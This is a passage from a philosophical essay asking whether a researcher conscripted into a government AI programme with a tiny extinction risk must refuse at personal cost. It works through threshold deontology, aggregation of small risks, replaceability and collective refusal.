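Cook's range is more convincing than his survey. It still has sharp boundaries, since saving the 101st passenger turns an option into a duty, but no single life turns a forbidden murder into a compulsory one. The stringency account and Johnson's argument also give threshold deontologists a reply to critics who call thresholds ad hoc. None of these replies establishes where the threshold is, but this matters only in cases near it. We can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet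 some men clearly are. The researcher's refusal averts 8,000 expected deaths when *d* is one in a million and 8 when it is one in a billion. If expected deaths count in the same way as certain ones, 8,000 is far more than Nagel's fifty or the 400 on Ellis's plane, and 8 is too few by either figure. If *d* is one in 80 million, her refusal averts 100 expected deaths, and nobody can say with much confidence whether that is enough.

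### From a licence to kill to a duty to sacrifice

So far, we have used thresholds to determine when a person may break a constraint. The researcher would ordinarily break no constraint by refusing, since she would not kill anyone or take anything from them. But her prerogative to protect herself might stop refusal from being a duty, so we need to know whether prerogatives have thresholds too.

The argument from *parity* is meant to show that they do:

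1. If a catastrophe is bad enough, Janik may kill an innocent bystander to prevent it.
2. The bystander's right not to be killed is stronger than anyone's permission to protect herself.
3. If a catastrophe is bad enough to override the stronger protection, it is bad enough to override the weaker one.
4. So if a catastrophe is bad enough, nobody is permitted to protect herself when her sacrifice would prevent it.

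The antidote case supports the second step, since the stranger's right not to be stabbed defeats the woman's permission to save herself. It would also be strange to hold that millions of lives outweigh the bystander's claim to live but that no number of lives could outweigh the researcher's.

The third step is less secure. When the danger overrides the constraint, Janik gains an option, because he may now do something that was forbidden but can still decline. The researcher loses an option when the danger overrides her prerogative, because she must now do something she was free to decline. Millions of lives might be enough to justify a killing without being enough to require a sacrifice, just as saving ten lives might justify beating up Jerry without requiring Gus to give up his car.

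Ordinary judgments about numbers support this reply. If fifty lives are enough to let Janik kill, then by parity nobody may refuse to die for more than fifty strangers, so *M* can't be higher than 50. But a donor may keep £1,000 instead of saving a life only if *M* is above about 18,000. Someone who accepts Nagel's figure and also lets the donor keep her money must think that far more lives are needed to defeat a permission than to defeat the prohibition on killing. This would be baffling if the prohibition were simply a stronger version of the permission, but it makes sense if saving lives can justify an act more easily than it can require one. A supporter of parity can avoid the clash by saying that *M* falls in emergencies, but must then explain why.

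Some philosophers defend prerogatives by arguing that a person who always had to do what was best would matter only as a means to the good. Alexander similarly objects that thresholds turn people into resources for others once enough lives are at stake. Cook and Johnson both disagree, because they think we can sacrifice the bystander and still respect him as a person. If they are right, a duty to refuse should be compatible with respect for the researcher too. She would at least be acting on her own judgment, whereas Janik doesn't consult the bystander.

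### A second detonator

The distinction between freeing and conscripting looks weaker if Janik *must* kill the bystander, as Johnson thinks. He is then conscripted too, since the danger means he has to do something that may haunt him for the rest of his life. It is also unclear whether morality can require him to take someone else's life without requiring him to give up his own.

Suppose the bystander and Janik each have a detonator inside them. Removing either detonator will stop the bomb and kill the person carrying it. Janik surely may not kill the bystander to spare himself, so if he still has a duty to stop the bomb, he has a duty to die. If he no longer has that duty, then he had to save the city when the only way was to kill someone else, but may let everyone die now that he can also save them without wronging anybody, which is hard to believe.

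Suppose the bystander is gone and the only detonator left is the one inside Janik. He has lost an option that he wasn't allowed to choose, so the loss should not change what he is obliged to do. If he was obliged to die when both detonators were available, he still is.

One can consistently resist this conclusion by denying that Janik ever had to kill. On this view, he may kill the bystander if nothing else will stop the bomb, but nobody is ever obliged to kill or to die, whatever the stakes. We might well think that a man who couldn't bring himself to cut open an innocent person had done nothing wrong, even though a city was lost. The parity argument is therefore strong against people who think that crossing a threshold makes killing a duty, but weak against those who think it only makes killing permissible. The researcher's case is also less like Janik's if *d* is tiny, because removing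 the detonator is certain to save the city.

### When a rival's victory is the catastrophe

Officials can use the parity argument too. Suppose they believe that a hostile country is building the same technology and that its victory would be a catastrophe. Each capable recruit makes that victory slightly less likely. They can then argue that the stakes override both the researcher's permission to stay out of the programme and any constraint against helping to put people at risk, so she has a duty to join rather than to refuse.

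The officials have the easier case in one respect, because joining would require her to give up her preferred career and perhaps her peace of mind, a much smaller sacrifice than ten years in prison. A cap on sacrifice could therefore excuse her from refusing without excusing her from joining. Someone who rejects parity because no emergency can conscript people would reject both duties, but someone who relies only on the size of the sacrifice needs another answer to the officials.

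Walzer gives the best-known account of when a government may break the usual moral rules to avoid defeat. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that Britain faced a *supreme emergency* early in the Second World War, when bombing German cities, and so deliberately killing civilians, seemed the only effective way to strike at Germany. Defeat was close, and losing to the Nazis would have been far worse than losing an ordinary war. Walzer thinks the emergency ended once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting on Britain's side, and he condemns the bombing of civilians after that point, including the destruction of Dresden in 1945.

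Governments already describe AI as a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and argued in it that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Those are good reasons to want to be ahead, but many countries have lived tolerably well without such advantages. To meet Walzer's standard, officials would have to show that a rival was close to winning and would use its lead to do something comparable to what the Nazis did. They would also have to show that no less dangerous course, such as an agreement with the rival to slow down, could prevent it.

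Even if a rival's victory would be that bad, the two arguments may not be equally strong. The researcher risks her own liberty if she refuses, but if she joins, she may help endanger people all over the world who never agreed to it. The officials therefore have to override a constraint as well as a prerogative. They could reply that the programme protects the public and that her refusal would leave people undefended, but a programme can protect people from one danger while exposing them to another.

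That points to a difference from Walzer's case. British bombs falling on Germany did not threaten to wipe out the people they were supposed to defend. A system that kills everyone would kill the citizens of the country that built it. Suppose joining lowers the chance of a rival's victory by an amount *a*, raises the chance of extinction by *d*, and has no other effects. If extinction would be 100 times as bad as the rival's victory, joining does more good than harm only when

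*a* > 100 × *d*.

If *d* is one in a million, her work would have to lower the chance of a rival's victory by more than one in 10,000.

Officials may answer that the rival is more reckless and that losing the race would make extinction more likely. If they are right, *d* could be negative, meaning her refusal would raise the risk she wants to reduce. Both sides would then be trying to prevent the same catastrophe, so only evidence about what her work would do, and not the size of the stakes, could help her decide between them.

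It may also matter who created the emergency. In another of Alexander's cases, only 99 hostages are near the terrorist's bomb, one too few to permit the police to torture his mother. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving closer to bring the number to 100. Cook thinks this is wrong because it uses the man as a means to justify another violation. A government acts similarly if it speeds up its AI programme, frightens a rival into doing the same and then tells researchers that the rival's progress obliges them to join. But Cook also thinks that once the man is in danger, the police may torture the mother. Likewise, researchers can't dismiss a real threat from a rival merely because their own government helped to produce it.

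Wonnell warns that threshold views are open to political abuse because they leave so much latitude in deciding which acts a constraint forbids and when it gives way. When officials exaggerate an emergency, other people can lose their liberty or their lives. A researcher who refuses because she exaggerates a danger will bear much of the harm herself, though others may suffer too if the country really needed her. This difference is a reason to demand better evidence from officials before they force anyone to join, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the rival.

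The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to build the atomic bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one first. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its own attempt, which removed the danger that he thought had justified joining. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had remarked months earlier that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

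## Whether many lives add up to a duty for one person

The researcher's argument for refusing and the officials' argument for joining both multiply a tiny change in risk by an enormous number of people. If *d* is one in a million, refusing lowers the risk of death for each of the eight billion people alive by one in a million. Added together, as in Premise 2, these reductions amount to 8,000 expected deaths averted. But each person stands to lose only their own life, and is in almost exactly the same danger whatever the researcher does.

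On *full aggregation*, this doesn't matter, because every gain or loss counts in proportion to its size, and enough small ones outweigh any large one. Act consequentialists add gains and losses this way. Scheffler's formula works the same way, except that it multiplies the researcher's own loss by *M* before comparing it with the total. Many philosophers who reject consequentialism also reject this way of adding.

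### One drug and six patients

The most radical critic is Taurek (1977), whose *Should the Numbers Count?* discusses a case from Philippa Foot. You own the only supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. David needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think you must save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David asking, "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for David, and each of the others would lose one life, just as he would, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as his.

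Now suppose the drug belongs to David. Taurek thinks David may take it himself without wronging the other five, because none of them has a claim to it and so the five together have no claim either. He thinks you may likewise give your own drug to David if he is your friend. Taurek argues that a real duty to save the five couldn't disappear just because you liked someone else better, so there was never such a duty. If you have no favourite, he thinks you should toss a coin. Sanders applies this to a choice between one person and ten billion, more people than are alive today, and each side still gets an even chance.

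Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David is permitted to save *himself*, so it doesn't follow that a bystander, who would lose nothing either way, may let the five die. Parfit also defends adding up what different people suffer. Someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one, and the total suffering is about the same if fifty people have one headache each. C. S. Lewis wrote that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain, because no one feels the total. Parfit thinks Lewis confused the claim that there is no more pain with the claim that it matters no more.

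Parfit's reply seems right, but it doesn't give the researcher a duty. She is in David's position rather than the bystander's, because her own liberty or life is at stake. Someone can therefore agree with Parfit that numbers count and still think she may put herself first. But Parfit adds that this priority has limits. A man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but not his umbrella. David's sacrifice would also save only five people, while the figure in the researcher's case is 8,000.

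### A football match and an electric shock

On a less radical view, numbers sometimes matter, but trivial losses cannot add up to a grave one. T. M. Scanlon supports this view with a case in which Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Most people think we must rescue him at once, however many millions are watching.

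Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, explains why. It holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes two restrictions on the grounds for rejecting a principle. People may object only to what the principle does to them, not to its effect on total welfare. And we must compare their complaints one at a time, so we weigh Jones's agony against each viewer's annoyance separately, and Jones's complaint is always stronger.

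In the researcher's case, one principle would let her join and another would require her to refuse. Each of the eight billion people could object to the first because it raises their risk of death by one in a million. She could object to the second because it sends her to prison for ten years, and her complaint is much stronger than anyone else's. If ten years in prison is a fifth as bad as death, *d* would have to exceed one in five before anyone had a stronger complaint than hers.

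Comparing complaints in pairs doesn't always favour her. If her refusal would certainly save one stranger's life, his complaint would be stronger than hers about prison, and she would have to refuse and go to prison. When the comparison does favour her, it is because the danger to each person is so small, not because she has special permission to look after herself.

### Why the better outcome may not be a duty

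In *Staking our future*, Mogensen uses the transmitter room case to argue against the broad stakes principle from Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft. He argues that if enough people are watching, the outcome in which Jones suffers and everyone else enjoys the match is *better*, but that we must still rescue Jones. If Mogensen is right, an option can be better by any amount without being a duty.

He supports the first claim with a *spectrum argument*. It is surely better to spare a much larger group slightly milder agony than to spare Jones an hour of agony. It is better still to spare an even larger group slightly milder pain than that. After enough steps, the group is enormous and each person's loss is no worse than missing the end of a football match. If each outcome is better than the one before, and "better than" is *transitive* (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is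 better than C), then it is better to let Jones suffer than to interrupt the match.

Mogensen argues that the same chain does not work for duty. At each step we ought to help the larger group, which seems to imply that we ought to leave Jones where he is. But Mogensen says that "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive, and he borrows a case from Johann Frick and Frances Kamm to show it. A train is heading for five people. We can turn it towards Ann, killing her, or push her into its path, which will stop it but leave her with a life barely worth living.

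- We ought to turn the train towards Ann rather than let the five die.
- We ought to let the five die rather than push Ann.
- But it is false that we ought to turn the train towards Ann rather than push her, since she would rather be injured than killed and nobody else would be worse off.

The first two judgments would imply the opposite of the third if "ought" were transitive. Someone could reject one of the three judgments, perhaps by insisting that we may push Ann to save five. But anyone who accepts all three can't use a chain of small steps to prove a duty exists.

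This weakens the inference from premise 2 to premise 5 in the five-premise argument. Averting 8,000 expected deaths may be vastly better than sparing one person prison, and the researcher may still have no duty to do it. But this shows only that the inference can fail. Whether it fails here depends on whether a small risk of death is like a missed football match.

### Complaints that are strong enough to count

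Scanlon's one-by-one comparison seems to go too far in some cases. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, notes that many people would save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm, but would let that person die to save a large number from being permanently bedridden. *Limited aggregation*, a view that Kamm outlined and Voorhoeve developed, fits both judgments. On this view, we may add up claims only if each is *relevant*, meaning close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side. Being permanently bedridden is close enough to death to count, unlike a headache.

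Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes that a claim is close enough in strength to the strongest opposing claim to count if we could sympathise with someone for putting her own claim first. We could sympathise with a woman who refused to spend the rest of her life in bed to save a stranger, but not with one who refused to put up with a headache. The prerogative to favour oneself therefore also determines which claims count. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, turns this idea into her *Sacrifice Test*, under which a harm is relevant to a greater harm only if a person would be permitted to refuse to suffer the lesser harm to save somebody else from the greater.

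She then applies the test to risks. Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. He must cross, so by the Sacrifice Test a very small risk of death is not relevant to a likely death. Similarly, a person surely has to accept a one-in-a-million risk of dying to save a stranger from execution, or even from ten years in prison. None of the eight billion complaints against the researcher would then be relevant to hers, so even together they would not count against it.

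The test gives a different result for the ferry captain with a gun to his head. Most of us would allow a passenger to refuse a 1% risk of death even if accepting it would save the captain, so the 3,000 passengers' complaints are relevant and we may add them up. Limited aggregation also doesn't excuse the operator who launches a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because it excuses only people who add very little to each person's danger.

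We can estimate how little by combining the test with Scheffler's formula. Under that formula, a person may refuse a risk of death to save one stranger only if the risk is at least one in *M*. If *M* is 1,000, nobody's complaint is relevant to the researcher's execution until *d* reaches one in 1,000. Under full aggregation with the same *M*, she had to accept execution once *d* passed one in 8 million.

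A higher *M* makes smaller risks relevant, because other people may put themselves first too, but it also gives her own life more weight against their total. These effects balance when *M* is about 89,000, the square root of eight billion, and even then she need not accept execution unless *d* is greater than about one in 89,000. If prison is a fifth as bad as death, the threshold for accepting it is about one in 450,000. So if *d* is one in a million, she has no duty to accept either penalty, whatever *M* is.

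The combination also has the strange consequence that letting people care *more* about their own lives can oblige her to give up hers. Suppose *d* is one in 10,000. If *M* is 1,000, she may join, because other people's complaints are too weak to count. If *M* is 100,000, their complaints count, and she must accept execution.

Another problem is that the researcher's duty depends on how many people share the same 8,000 expected deaths. With *M* at 1,000, she must accept execution to save eight million people from a one-in-1,000 risk each. If the same expected deaths are spread over slightly more people, each at slightly less risk, she is free to join. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that any threshold has a sharp edge, but this one differs from Nagel's. Crossing Nagel's threshold of fifty deaths means that one more person is in danger, whereas here 8,000 expected deaths go from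 counting in full to counting for nothing, although the total hasn't changed.

### Prospects and outcomes

So far we have measured each person's complaint by how much the researcher's choice affects that person's chances. This is an *ex ante* complaint, which belongs to a particular person before anyone knows what will happen. An *ex post* complaint belongs to whoever ends up suffering the harm, even if nobody yet knows who that will be.

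Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) illustrates the difference with a case adapted from Norman Daniels. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five available doses of a medicine. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest complaint, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces only a one-in-five risk. Ex post, the complaints are equal, because one person will die whether Bernard or the other five get the medicine.

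Suppose the government instead orders the researcher to help run a factory whose fumes will give everyone on Earth an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. Her refusal would keep them all safe, but if she complies, about 8,000 people will almost certainly die. Ex ante, each person's complaint is still too weak to count against ten years in prison. Ex post, each of the roughly 8,000 victims loses more than she would in prison, so their complaints are relevant and she must refuse. Limited aggregation therefore gives opposite answers under the two standards.

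The ex ante standard lets us justify a policy to each person. Suppose that one person in a million will die of a disease, and a pill would prevent it but make everyone who takes it feel sick. Each person would sensibly prefer the tiny risk to the nausea. Under the ex post standard, everyone should take the pill anyway, because one death outweighs any number of upset stomachs. This seems to benefit no one, judging by what each person has reason to want beforehand.

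The ex post standard is better when we can predict how many people will die. The factory's victims still die, even though we couldn't name them in advance. Mogensen gives a similar case, a choice between curing one dying patient and vaccinating a whole population. If a near-certain benefit to one person always came before tiny benefits to many, we would have to cure the patient even if the vaccine would save billions. He thinks nobody should take that view seriously. He uses the transmitter room against the broad stakes principle, but not to dismiss small chances of saving many people.

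### When everyone dies or nobody does

Curran shows why the ex post standard may not also require the researcher to refuse to join the AI programme, even though every victim of a catastrophe would lose a life. In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI disaster kills all 100 million people in a country, averting 50 expected deaths.

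The disaster will kill all 100 million citizens or none of them. If each ran a separate risk, Arthur could expect the research to save about fifty people. Curran lists a complaint of death for each citizen and discounts it by the 99.99995% chance that the research makes no difference to it. These complaints are as weak ex post as they were ex ante, so Arthur must treat the ten patients. If he let them die, he couldn't tell them that he did it to save fifty others, because he was almost certain that the research would save nobody.

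The researcher's case has the same structure. If *d* is one in a million, each complaint against her joining is one of death, discounted by 99.9999%. She may therefore join the AI programme, whereas she must refuse to work at the factory, even though refusing would avert 8,000 expected deaths in either case. Curran accepts this kind of result because she thinks averages matter only when they show what we can actually expect to happen.

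Curran discusses Kacper Kowalczyk's suggestion for avoiding it, which is to decide which complaints are relevant *before* discounting them. Death is certainly relevant when weighed against ten years in prison, so all eight billion complaints would count. Discounting them would then leave a total of 8,000 deaths.

Curran objects that this would make us absurdly cautious. A new flight path might save many passengers time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a minute risk from a falling plane. If we compare death with delay before taking account of how unlikely death is, the passengers' complaints no longer count, and we could never allow the flights.

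Her objection works against a rule that uses undiscounted deaths to exclude other people's complaints, but not against one that uses them only to let complaints in. Such a rule could count a person's complaint if the loss they might suffer, before discounting for its probability, is comparable to the strongest opposing complaint after discounting. The islander's possible death would count, but so would the passengers' delay, since a tiny risk of death is not so much worse than a long delay. Jones would still defeat the football fans, because his agony is certain. The researcher would face the full 8,000. A defender of this rule would have to explain why probability affects how much a loss weighs but not whether it is considered at all. One answer is that a person whose life is in danger has something serious at stake, however small the danger.

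The table shows what counts against the researcher's ten years in prison when *d* is one in a million.

| Way of counting | The factory, which will kill about 8,000 people | The AI programme, which will kill everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 8,000 deaths | 8,000 expected deaths |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Nothing | Nothing |
| Limited aggregation, ex post, discounting first | About 8,000 deaths | Nothing |
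| Limited aggregation, ex post, judging relevance first | About 8,000 deaths | 8,000 expected deaths |

### A volcano above a city

Curran tests her conclusion on the case of a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below it. The government can pay either for engineering works that would make the city safe or for treatment that would save one patient, Donald. The works would avert 5,000 expected deaths, but each citizen's complaint is discounted by 99.95% because the eruption is so unlikely. If complaints that weak can't count against Donald's, the government must treat him and leave the city at risk, which Curran agrees is hard to believe.

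She suggests that the government can justify a whole programme of protection against disasters. One barrier will probably never save anyone, but a country that prepares for floods, earthquakes and eruptions in many places can expect to save lives eventually. She admits that this reasoning also justifies useless projects, since a worthless barrier could be part of a programme that saves lives overall.

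Her other reply concerns why the chance of saving anyone is small. The barrier will work if the volcano erupts, and the volcano will probably erupt eventually. We have so little control over the far future that attempts to shape it are unlikely to succeed, even if disaster is certain without them. The researcher's refusal looks more like these attempts. If the programme is going to end in catastrophe, one absence from a staff of hundreds probably won't prevent it, and waiting longer won't make the refusal more effective.

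Limited aggregation could handle the volcano case without either reply. We may well allow someone to refuse a 0.05% (one-in-2,000) risk of death even to save a stranger. That would make the citizens' complaints relevant to Donald's, but not complaints about a one-in-a-million risk. Suppose the government could instead build a defence against asteroids that lowered everyone's risk of death by one in a million. It still seems wrong to say that the government must pay for Donald's treatment instead, when the defence would make eight billion people safer. This is good evidence that very small risks do add up, even when either everyone will die or no one will.

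But a government that builds the defence is choosing between other people's complaints. If Donald owned his treatment, as David owned the drug, we wouldn't readily conclude that he must sell it to help pay for the defence. Accepting that the risks add up removes one of the researcher's reasons for joining, but she may still have her prerogative.

### People who would never exist

Extinction would also prevent the 10^16 future lives that Mogensen's conservative estimate allows for. Under full aggregation, these could far outweigh the eight billion. But Curran's conclusion still follows even if, as she assumes for the sake of argument, future people have complaints just as we do. If each complaint is too weak to be relevant, adding more of them doesn't make any of them relevant.

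She also assumes that the size of the future population is fixed, which it can't be if humanity might die out. If the researcher joins and everyone dies, the people who would have lived later never exist, so none of them is worse off. If humanity survives, they do exist. Either way, no future person can object that the researcher deprived them of a happy life by joining. On Scanlon's theory, then, extinction gives the researcher no duty beyond the one she owes to people who are alive or will be.

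Someone who cares about value as well as complaints may think the absence of all those happy lives would still be a terrible loss. Mogensen grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it creates a duty. He begins with the case of Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Assuming blindness makes a life go worse, most people think she ought to wait, although waiting wouldn't benefit the child she would otherwise have had.

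Mogensen compares each of Hiroko's options with having no child. She could permissibly have a blind child if the alternative were no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the alternative were a sighted child. This suggests that she may have a blind child instead of a sighted one. He admits that this doesn't prove it, because permissions don't always form chains either. You may break a lunch date to save a life at great risk to yourself, and you may play video games instead of taking that risk, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. He still thinks that, given the two permissions, anyone who says Hiroko must wait owes us an explanation.

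Mogensen's own proposal, the *Non-Requiring View*, uses Gert's distinction between a reason's strength to justify an act and its strength to require one. The prospect of a happy life can justify creating it, even if this makes others somewhat worse off, but cannot require it. This explains why a couple may have a child but need not. Mogensen argues that larger numbers don't change the result. If Hiroko may decline to wait once, she may decline every time she faces such a choice, even though the total difference in value grows without limit.

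On this view, future generations might help justify the researcher in breaking a promise in order to refuse, but they could not require her to go to prison. Suppose nobody alive wanted children or cared whether humanity continued, and pressing a button would bring about a billion years of happy lives at no cost to anyone. The view has the uncomfortable implication that pressing it would be optional. Many people would accept that creating one extra child is optional, but not that creating the whole future of humanity is, and they could say that Mogensen's cases about parents involve too few lives to settle the matter.

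Mogensen also considers an asymmetrical version, on which the prospect of a *miserable* life does have requiring strength, so a couple must not knowingly create one. A catastrophe in which AI systems kept people alive in misery could then add more to the researcher's duty than extinction would, because it would leave future people with grounds for complaint. If her refusal reduced the chance of that outcome by only one in a million, their complaints would still add to her duty only under a rule that lets such small risks add up.

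## What a single refusal changes

However we add up small risks, they can give the researcher a duty to refuse only if refusing makes a catastrophe less likely. According to Premise 1, it would. But the government will look for someone to replace her, and that person may be less careful.

### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams raised this problem in 1973, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with J. J. C. Smart. His example is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to decline. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he says the research will continue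 regardless, and that if George declines, the post will go to a contemporary who has no scruples and would push the work along faster.

Utilitarians will say that George should obviously take the post, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thinks they are wrong. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so in principle it makes no difference to them whether George or his rival does the research. Williams thinks each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. His complaint about abandoned projects applies here too, since George would have to drop his opposition to these weapons because his rival's plans had changed which choice has the best consequences.

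A utilitarian can count the misery George would feel in the laboratory, but if taking the post is otherwise best, she must also regard that misery as irrational and give it little weight. George would feel bad because he believes the work is wrong, and he needs to assess that belief rather than his misery.

If the older chemist is right, George's refusal speeds up the development of the weapons, so premise 1 is false in his case. Any duty he has to refuse must have another basis, such as a duty not to be complicit. Williams's own reason wouldn't give everyone a duty to refuse, because a chemist who had never minded these weapons would betray no commitment by working on them.

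Williams is less sure about Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, though not obviously. If the researcher knew that a reckless replacement would raise the risk of extinction by one in a million, her refusal would add 8,000 expected deaths, and in that respect her position may be closer to Jim's than to George's. It would still differ from Jim's, because he can see the captives, who are begging him to accept, and knows they will die if he refuses. Williams suggests that it may matter whether the people at risk are actual and present or merely somewhere else.

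### Who takes the empty post

George knows who will replace him. The researcher has to guess. Suppose that leaving her post empty would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, while a keener replacement would raise it by one in a million. If *v* is the chance that the post stays empty,

*d* = *v* × 1/100,000 − (1 − *v*) × 1/1,000,000.

This is positive if *v* is more than one in 11. If there is a 50% chance that the post stays empty, her refusal averts 36,000 expected deaths. If the chance is only 1%, her refusal adds about 7,000 expected deaths. The older chemist's argument therefore depends on replacements being easy to find. That may be true for new chemistry graduates but not for the few people who can train the most advanced AI systems.

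The effect of her refusal also depends on where her replacement comes from. If the government moves him from another dangerous project, that project loses a worker, and her refusal may reduce the danger from that project instead. If he would otherwise have been teaching, no other dangerous project loses a worker to offset his arrival.

Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, calls this the problem of pre-emption and also finds it in Williams. Utilitarians want each person to make a difference and everyone together to achieve the best outcome, but these aims can conflict. If a hundred qualified people would each take the post whenever the others declined, none of them makes a difference by declining alone, but the post would stay empty if they all declined.

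### Being the three-hundredth to refuse

She may also make a difference as one of many refusers. Suppose the programme employs 1,000 specialists whom the government can't replace, and the programme has to stop if at least 300 refuse. Stopping would cut the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Her refusal then affects whether the programme stops only if exactly 299 of her 999 colleagues refuse, since with fewer it continues whatever she does and with more it stops without her.

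If she has no idea what her colleagues will do, she might treat every number of refusers from 0 to 999 as equally likely. She then has a one-in-1,000 chance of being decisive, so

*d* = 1/1,000 × 5/100 = 1/20,000,

and her refusal averts 400,000 expected deaths. On Scheffler's formula, that is enough to require her to accept execution even if she may count her own life 100,000 times over.

Now suppose she knows her colleagues better, and thinks each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. She should expect about ten to refuse. The probability that exactly 299 do has more than 300 zeros after the decimal point, so *d* is effectively zero. The table gives the results for other probabilities.

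| What she believes about her 999 colleagues | Chance that exactly 299 refuse | *d* | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number of refusers is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Each refuses with probability 1% | Less than 1 in 10^300 | Practically zero | None |
| Each refuses with probability 20% | 1 in 40 trillion | 1 in 800 trillion | 0.00001 |
| Each refuses with probability 25% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 360,000 | 22,000 |
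| Each refuses with probability 30% | 1 in 36 | 1 in 730 | 11 million |
| Each refuses with probability 40% | 1 in 120 billion | 1 in 2 trillion | 0.003 |

The number of lives at stake is the same in every row, and only her view of her colleagues changes. A fairly small change in that view can leave her with no reason to refuse where she previously had an overwhelming one.

Real colleagues don't decide independently, because they read the same reports and talk to each other. She will also be unsure how willing they are to refuse. If she thinks every probability of refusal from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the calculation gives exactly the result in the top row. If she is 99% sure that each colleague has only a 1% chance of refusing, and otherwise considers every probability equally likely, *d* is one in 2 million and she averts 4,000 expected deaths. Nearly all of that figure comes from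 the small chance that she has badly misjudged her colleagues.

### What people can do together

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Each of the 1,000 specialists could truthfully say that if all the others have joined, even though together they could stop it.

Shelly Kagan thinks consequentialists can handle such cases by counting small chances. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarises his argument with the example of buying a chicken. If a shop orders *N* more chickens each time it sells *N*, one shopper has a one-in-*N* chance of causing *N* deaths, or one expected death. Similarly, stopping the programme averts 400 million expected deaths, so a refusal with a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping it averts 400,000 expected deaths.

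Mark Budolfson rejects this answer in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes his objection, we may know enough about a supply chain, including its slack, to be confident that we are far from the point at which an order changes. The average is then a poor guide to the effect of our own purchase. A researcher who expects ten refusers is in the same position. But if only ten people are willing to refuse, they can't stop the programme even together unless they persuade another 290, so a consequentialist who tells them that refusing is useless isn't giving them bad advice.

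In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Derek Parfit (1988) withdraws his earlier claim that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm, even if the act alone makes no difference. He says that "the mistake was mine". The earlier claim would give each specialist a reason to refuse even when too few others will. If his later view is right, the researcher can't get a duty from the fact that 300 people could stop the programme, and she has to ask what her own refusal might change.

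Julia Nefsky doubts that multiplying small chances by large harms is the right way to work out people's duties. In Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Ms. Lavish drives her large car for fun every Sunday, while Ms. Green hardly drives at all but occasionally takes an old car to the woods to go hiking. One of Lavish's drives produces the same emissions and gives the same pleasure as one of Green's. If the expected harm of a drive is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong by driving every week. If the harm does outweigh the pleasure, Green acts wrongly by driving to the woods. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

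The same can happen with refusals. Suppose the government orders two researchers to join, one who has never done anything about the danger and one who has already lost her job for warning people about it. If *d* is the same for both, the multiplication gives them the same duty, though many of us would ask less of the second. Nefsky thinks climate duties must be *imperfect*, meaning that they leave people some freedom about when and how to fulfil them. An imperfect duty might allow the second researcher to do her part without going to prison, perhaps by supporting the families of people who do.

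Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that we first need to explain how one person's act can help to achieve something, and can then add other moral considerations. On this view, we can't ignore the outcome and say that she must refuse simply because of what she would be taking part in. Jägerstätter is a difficult example for applying this argument to refusing military service, since his reason for refusing didn't depend on stopping the war.

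### Speaking out and signing up

A quiet refusal adds one person to those who refuse, but a public one may also change how many others do. Suppose that each colleague would refuse with a probability of 28%, and that hearing the researcher explain her reasons would raise this to 30%. The chance that the programme stops then rises from about 8% if she joins to about 53% if she refuses in public, and *d* is more than one in 50. But if her explanation raises the probability only from 1% to 3%, about thirty people refuse instead of ten, and the programme carries on.

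This suggests that she should try to find out what the others would do before she commits herself. The specialists could sign a pledge to refuse if and only if at least 300 of them sign. Nobody would then go to prison for a refusal that had no chance of stopping anything. Signing therefore requires a much smaller sacrifice, on average, than refusing alone, so a duty to sign is easier to defend.

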